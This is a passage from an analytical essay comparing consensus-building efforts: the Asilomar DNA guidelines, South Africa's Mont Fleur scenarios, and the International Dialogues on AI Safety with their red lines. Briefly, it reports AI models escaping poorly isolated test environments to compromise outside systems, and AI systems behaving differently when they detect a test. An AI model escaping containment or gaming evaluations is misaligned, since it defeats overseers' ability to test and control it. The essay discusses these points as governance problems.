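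Evidence soon began to lower estimates of the risk. At a 1977 workshop in Falmouth, Massachusetts, specialists in infectious disease concluded that the laboratory strain of *E. coli* was very unlikely to become an epidemic pathogen. NIH scientists then put the DNA of a mouse virus into bacteria. Mice exposed to these bacteria were far less likely to be infected than mice exposed to the virus itself. NIH relaxed the guidelines substantially from January 1979 and again in the early 1980s, by which time most experiments needed no special approval.

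The original sorting lasted about two and a half years, but NIH's guidelines still match containment to estimated risk. The categories made this possible because biologists who changed their minds about a kind of experiment could move it to another category and leave the rest alone. A flat ban would have forced them to reopen the whole argument, and a memorable story about an escaped germ might have been just as hard to adjust.

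Asilomar's success was probably not due to the categories alone. Its central question could be tested on mice within a few years, an advantage the AI debate lacks, and its participants shared a profession and a wish to resume work.

The scheme was not designed for an experiment that scientists at the University of California proposed in the early 1980s. They wanted to spray altered bacteria on crops to protect them from frost. The bacteria had to survive outdoors to work, so better containment could not make the test acceptable. People had to say what they were afraid of, such as disruption of the weather or of other species, and how likely it was. NIH approved the test in 1983, but opponents went to court and a judge blocked it the next year. The field tests took place in 1987. The Asilomar organisers had also kept germ warfare and the alteration of human beings off the agenda, which made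 agreement easier in 1975 but left both disputes for later.

### Four stories for South Africa

By September 1991, South Africa's white government had released Nelson Mandela and begun to negotiate, but nobody knew whether the talks would succeed. In a book extract on AbeBooks, Adam Kahane, who ran the Mont Fleur workshops, repeats a joke from the time that the country had a practical option, praying for angels to come down and solve its problems, and a miraculous one, people talking to each other.

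The project was more partisan at first. Pieter le Roux and Vincent Maphai of the University of the Western Cape wanted the opposition to have its own scenarios, since large companies had already produced several. They consulted members of the African National Congress (ANC), Mandela's movement, and the more radical Pan Africanist Congress. Kahane was a scenario planner from Shell. According to Reos Partners, the consulting firm he later helped to found, the team included civil servants, academics, trade unionists and business people, and a German foundation and the Swiss development agency funded the project.

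Just over 20 people took part. According to Daily Maverick, a South African news site, they included Trevor Manuel and Tito Mboweni, who worked on economic policy for the ANC; the retail magnate Christo Wiese; and Johann Liebenberg, a mining industry executive. Participants came as individuals and did not have to report to a party or defend its line.

The team met for three days each in September 1991, November 1991 and March 1992. Members first told as many stories as they could about the next ten years. Listeners could ask why something would happen or what would happen next, but could not object just because they disliked it. Kahane recalls that a Pan Africanist official told a story in which China's army helped the liberation movements to win, and gave it up once he had to explain why China would do that. DNA India's *Flight of the Flamingos* reports that the team narrowed 30 stories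 to nine and then to four.

Three yes-or-no questions connect the four.

1. Do the parties negotiate a settlement? If not, the country gets *Ostrich*, in which the white government sticks its head in the sand.
2. Is the transition quick and decisive? If not, it gets *Lame Duck*, in which a weak government tries to please everyone and satisfies no one.
3. Are the new government's economic policies sustainable? If not, it gets *Icarus*, in which a popular black government spends far beyond its means and the economy crashes. If they are, it gets *Flight of the Flamingos*, in which everyone rises slowly and together.

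The stories therefore rested on a small framework of three questions. People who agreed on those questions could work out where the others thought the country was heading, even if their politics differed.

*Icarus* was the most unusual of the four scenarios. Business economists had been warning the ANC about overspending for years, and the ANC had good reason to suspect their motives. This time the warning came from a team that included two of the ANC's own economic planners. The team also had to say only that the ANC could overspend, not that it would.

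### How far the birds flew

The team published the scenarios as a newspaper supplement, made a 30-minute video with cartoons, and presented them to more than 50 groups, including the leaders of several political parties. The University of the Western Cape's *Future options for SA to go public* (1992) announced a press launch at Johannesburg's main airport on 27 August. President F. W. de Klerk reportedly responded to the scenarios by saying that he was not an ostrich.

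Members of the team later came to power, so the scenarios could influence policy more easily than the Sigma games could. Manuel was finance minister from 1996 to 2009, and Mboweni became governor of the central bank in 1999. In June 1996 the government adopted a programme that aimed to cut its budget deficit to 3% of national income, roughly what a government trying to avoid the *Icarus* scenario would do. Daily Maverick considers *Flight of the Flamingos* a fairly accurate forecast of the growth and careful budgets under Mandela and his successor, Thabo Mbeki.

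But the forecast's accuracy doesn't show that it influenced policy, and the main evidence that it did comes from the participants. In an interview several years later, Manuel said that Mont Fleur had not led directly to government policy, but that much of the policy went back to it. He had every reason to be sincere, but also some reason to prefer a story in which the policy came from conversations among South Africans and not, as critics on the left thought, from bankers.

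There is little evidence of Mont Fleur's influence from outside the team, and much of it fits other explanations equally well. South Africa promised restraint when it borrowed $850 million from the International Monetary Fund in December 1993, and the rand fell sharply in early 1996, shortly before the new programme. Foresight for Development's *Scenarios of change in South Africa* describes earlier scenarios by Clem Sunter of the mining company Anglo American. His "High Road" and "Low Road" drew an enormous public response from 1986, and he also presented his ideas to the ANC's leaders. If several sets of scenarios made the same case for compromise and caution, the effect of any one is hard to isolate. Some South Africans mocked the genre as a morality play, with hell on one side and heaven on the other. A cabinet paper or minutes citing *Icarus* would be much better evidence, but nobody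 seems to have published any.

The evidence that Mont Fleur created a shared language is stronger. The Mail & Guardian, which published the scenarios in 1992, was still discussing them in 2007, and the Daily Maverick brought them up again later. The scenarios' names were easy to remember, which fits the experiments in which people recalled stories better than statistics.

Agreement on economic policy did not last nearly as long. The ANC's trade union allies had supported its campaign for majority rule, but they attacked the 1996 programme almost at once because they thought it sacrificed jobs to please investors. Both sides could say they wanted the Flamingos scenario. The scenarios included a warning against "unsustainable" spending, but they did not specify how large a deficit was unsustainable or how much unemployment to accept to avoid one. These omissions mattered when the government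 had to choose a number. Unemployment rose over the decade that the scenarios covered, so not everyone shared in the gains that the Flamingos scenario described.

Mont Fleur had no comparison group, so its results can't establish that the format produced whatever agreement there was. Nine days of meetings among influential people might have helped even without the scenario work. Controlled studies of scenario planning give little reason to expect the method alone to bring experts into agreement.

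### The International Dialogues on AI Safety

The founders of the dialogues were already close to agreeing about the danger, and the differences they had to overcome were between countries. Yoshua Bengio and Andrew Yao, both winners of the Turing Award, computing's highest honour, called the first meeting in October 2023 with Stuart Russell of Berkeley and Ya-Qin Zhang of Tsinghua University in Beijing. They gathered scientists from the United States, China, Britain, Canada and Europe at Ditchley Park, a country house near Oxford, just before the British government's AI safety summit.

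| Meeting | Signatories listed | Main subject | Main requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oxford, October 2023 | 19 | Unacceptable risks from uncontrolled AI | Define red lines, and be able to shut down a system that crosses one |
| Beijing, March 2024 | 24 | Catastrophic and existential risks | Respect five specific red lines |
| Venice, September 2024 | 31 | Emergencies and verification | Prepare jointly for emergencies, make developers prove safety, fund ways of checking claims |
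| Shanghai, July 2025 | 32 | AI systems that deceive people | Evaluate and monitor advanced models, set red lines that others can verify |
| London, April 2026 | Bengio, Yao, Russell, Zhang and others | Cyberattacks and biological misuse | Set thresholds that trigger testing and delay a model's release |

The dialogues' website, IDAIS, lists the signatories from the first four meetings. Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Turing Award and a Nobel Prize, signed from Beijing onward. The Chinese signatories include Fu Ying, a former deputy foreign minister, and people from the AI companies Zhipu and ByteDance. An Anthropic researcher signed in Venice and Shanghai. Only six people signed all four statements, and two of them, Fynn Heide and Adam Gleave, run organisations involved in the dialogues. A small core therefore kept the wording consistent as other signatories changed.

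Well-known sceptics are missing from the dialogues. In October 2026, about 400 scientists published a separate letter asking for an international body to oversee how developers contain AI systems capable of cyberattacks. Hinton and Bengio signed it and Yann LeCun did not, according to The News International's *Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio join 400 scientists calling for global AI oversight* (2026). LeCun thinks that recent security incidents came from engineering failures and are not signs of an existential risk. The dialogues show that Chinese and Western scientists who worry about AI can agree on a text, but they don't show whether Omar would sign it.

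### From general risk to red lines

The signatories at Oxford already wanted red lines but did not specify any. Their statement, reproduced in *Prominent AI Scientists from China and the West Propose Joint Strategy* from CHAI, Russell's centre at Berkeley, recommends immediately terminating any system that crosses a red line, including all its copies. The signatories agreed on an abstraction, which is the kind of agreement that helps people write constitutions.

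Five months later in Beijing they filled the gap. IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024) gives five lines, which in plainer words are:

- No AI system should copy or improve itself without "explicit human approval and assistance".
- No system should take actions that unduly increase its own power and influence.
- No system should substantially help anyone to design weapons of mass destruction.
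- No system should be able to carry out, by itself, cyberattacks that cause serious financial losses or similar harm.
- No system should be able to consistently mislead its designers or regulators about whether it could cross the other lines.

A divided group can agree on these lines because nobody has to estimate the chance of extinction to support them. A Chinese official worried about terrorists and an American professor worried about runaway machines can both want the third and fourth lines. IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good*, signed in Venice, built on the list. Under its proposals, developers would have to demonstrate to their own governments that a system would not cross red lines such as those from Beijing, and countries could make market access depend on compliance. In Shanghai the following year, signatories again asked for red lines, this time with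 an international body to coordinate standards and verification.

The wording has therefore lasted through several meetings, but its qualifiers leave room for disagreement. If a company's AI does most of the work of designing its successor, while engineers approve each stage and help with a few, the company has probably respected the first line, since people approved and assisted. That would satisfy someone who supported the line to keep a human legally responsible, but alarm someone who supported it to prevent an uncontrollable acceleration. This case is no longer remote. In September 2026, civil society organisations used the UN General Assembly to ask governments to limit such self-improvement, in AI Safety Connect's *Statement on RSI 2026* (2026).

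The fourth line has similar problems. The News International reports that AI models have escaped badly isolated test environments and compromised outside systems. Whether such an incident crosses the line depends on how much loss counts as "serious". Someone who wanted to prevent financial loss would judge the incident by the amount lost, but that amount would be irrelevant to someone who feared the escape itself.

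### The London statement

The latest statement came from a meeting at the Royal Society in London from 17 to 19 April 2026. Tsinghua AIR (2026), the institute Zhang founded, published it in English and Chinese. The signatories expected groups with few resources to gain some of states' cyberattack abilities within a year, and warned that biological misuse would soon follow. The focus had shifted from what AI might do on its own to how people might misuse it, and the signatories mentioned loss of control over AI only near the end, as one of the broader risks ahead.

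This makes it easier to agree on a shared text, since the US and Chinese governments both fear attacks on their hospitals and power grids, whatever they think about superintelligence. It also commits the signatories to a testable prediction. If small groups have not gained such abilities by April 2027, readers will have reason to trust the next statement less.

The London statement is close to Asilomar in form. The signatories want governments and developers to agree on thresholds of cyber ability. A model that crossed a threshold would have to be tested before release, and its developer might have to delay wider access. The signatories want these rules in "a legal compact rather than voluntary commitments alone". For biology, they propose tiers of oversight modelled on laboratory biosafety levels.

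Categories of this kind could be revised as new evidence emerges, as the NIH guidelines were, if governments can agree on measurements. That will be harder than it was for bacteria, because a biologist could count how many *E. coli* survived, but an AI system may perform differently when it detects a test, the problem the scientists discussed in Shanghai. A developer also can't recall a model once anyone can download it, so a category that turns out to be too lenient may be impossible to correct.

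### What governments did with the statements

The dialogues' clearest success has been giving scientists access to decision-makers. The scientists took the Beijing red lines to senior Chinese officials the day after agreeing on them, and IDAIS reports that the officials "expressed enthusiasm". In Venice they presented their proposals to policymakers, including Mary Robinson, a former president of Ireland, who also signed. After the Shanghai meeting they met senior Chinese officials and technology executives, and Hinton held private meetings, according to AI Safety in China's *Special Edition*.

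Officials can easily express enthusiasm at a meeting without acting on it, and the organisers are the ones reporting it. It is also hard to tell whether the organisers raised a new concern with Chinese leaders or the leaders already had it. AI Safety in China notes that Zheng Nanning, an expert who had briefed the Politburo on AI in April 2025, warned that summer that AI might improve itself beyond human control. MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026) collects similar remarks by Chinese leaders, including one about ensuring that people can press a stop button. The scientists may have influenced some of these remarks, but the officials have other advisers.

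Outside China, the phrase "red lines" has spread further than any specific red line. In September 2025 more than 200 people, including ten Nobel laureates, asked governments to agree on red lines for AI by the end of 2026. Transformer's *Nobel laureates and AI developers call for 'red lines' on AI* predicted that the call would have little effect on governments, mainly because of American opposition. At the first UN dialogue on AI governance, in 2026, Secretary-General António Guterres named red lines as one of four priorities, according to IISD, a research organisation that reports on UN meetings. Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* reports that most groups ranked safety first in their written submissions before the dialogue, while governments were the only group to give priority to building up countries' ability to use and manage AI.

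Saad Siddiqui, who works for the Safe AI Forum, the dialogues' main organiser, said in a March 2026 interview with the Center for Global AI Innovative Governance (2026) in Shanghai that progress on binding rules for companies had slowed and that governments had become less enthusiastic about safety summits. He saw verification as the next important subject.

In September, leaders of 21 countries and the European Commission called for mandatory testing of the most advanced AI and raised the possibility of an international oversight body (Stanciuc, 2026, *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*). In the same month, President Xi Jinping visited the White House, and the United States and China began a dialogue on AI (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *The US and China Begin a Dialogue on AI*). Both steps resemble requests in the International Dialogues' statements, but they also followed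 months of alarm about AI-enabled cyberattacks, which could have led to them without the International Dialogues.

The *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (Government.nl, 2026), dated 10 November, begins by reaffirming a shared interest in AI that is "safe, secure, useful, and widely available to all". Governments that want strict limits and those that mostly want to sell more AI can both sign that sentence. The red lines campaigners asked for an agreement by the end of December, and no government appears to have announced one.
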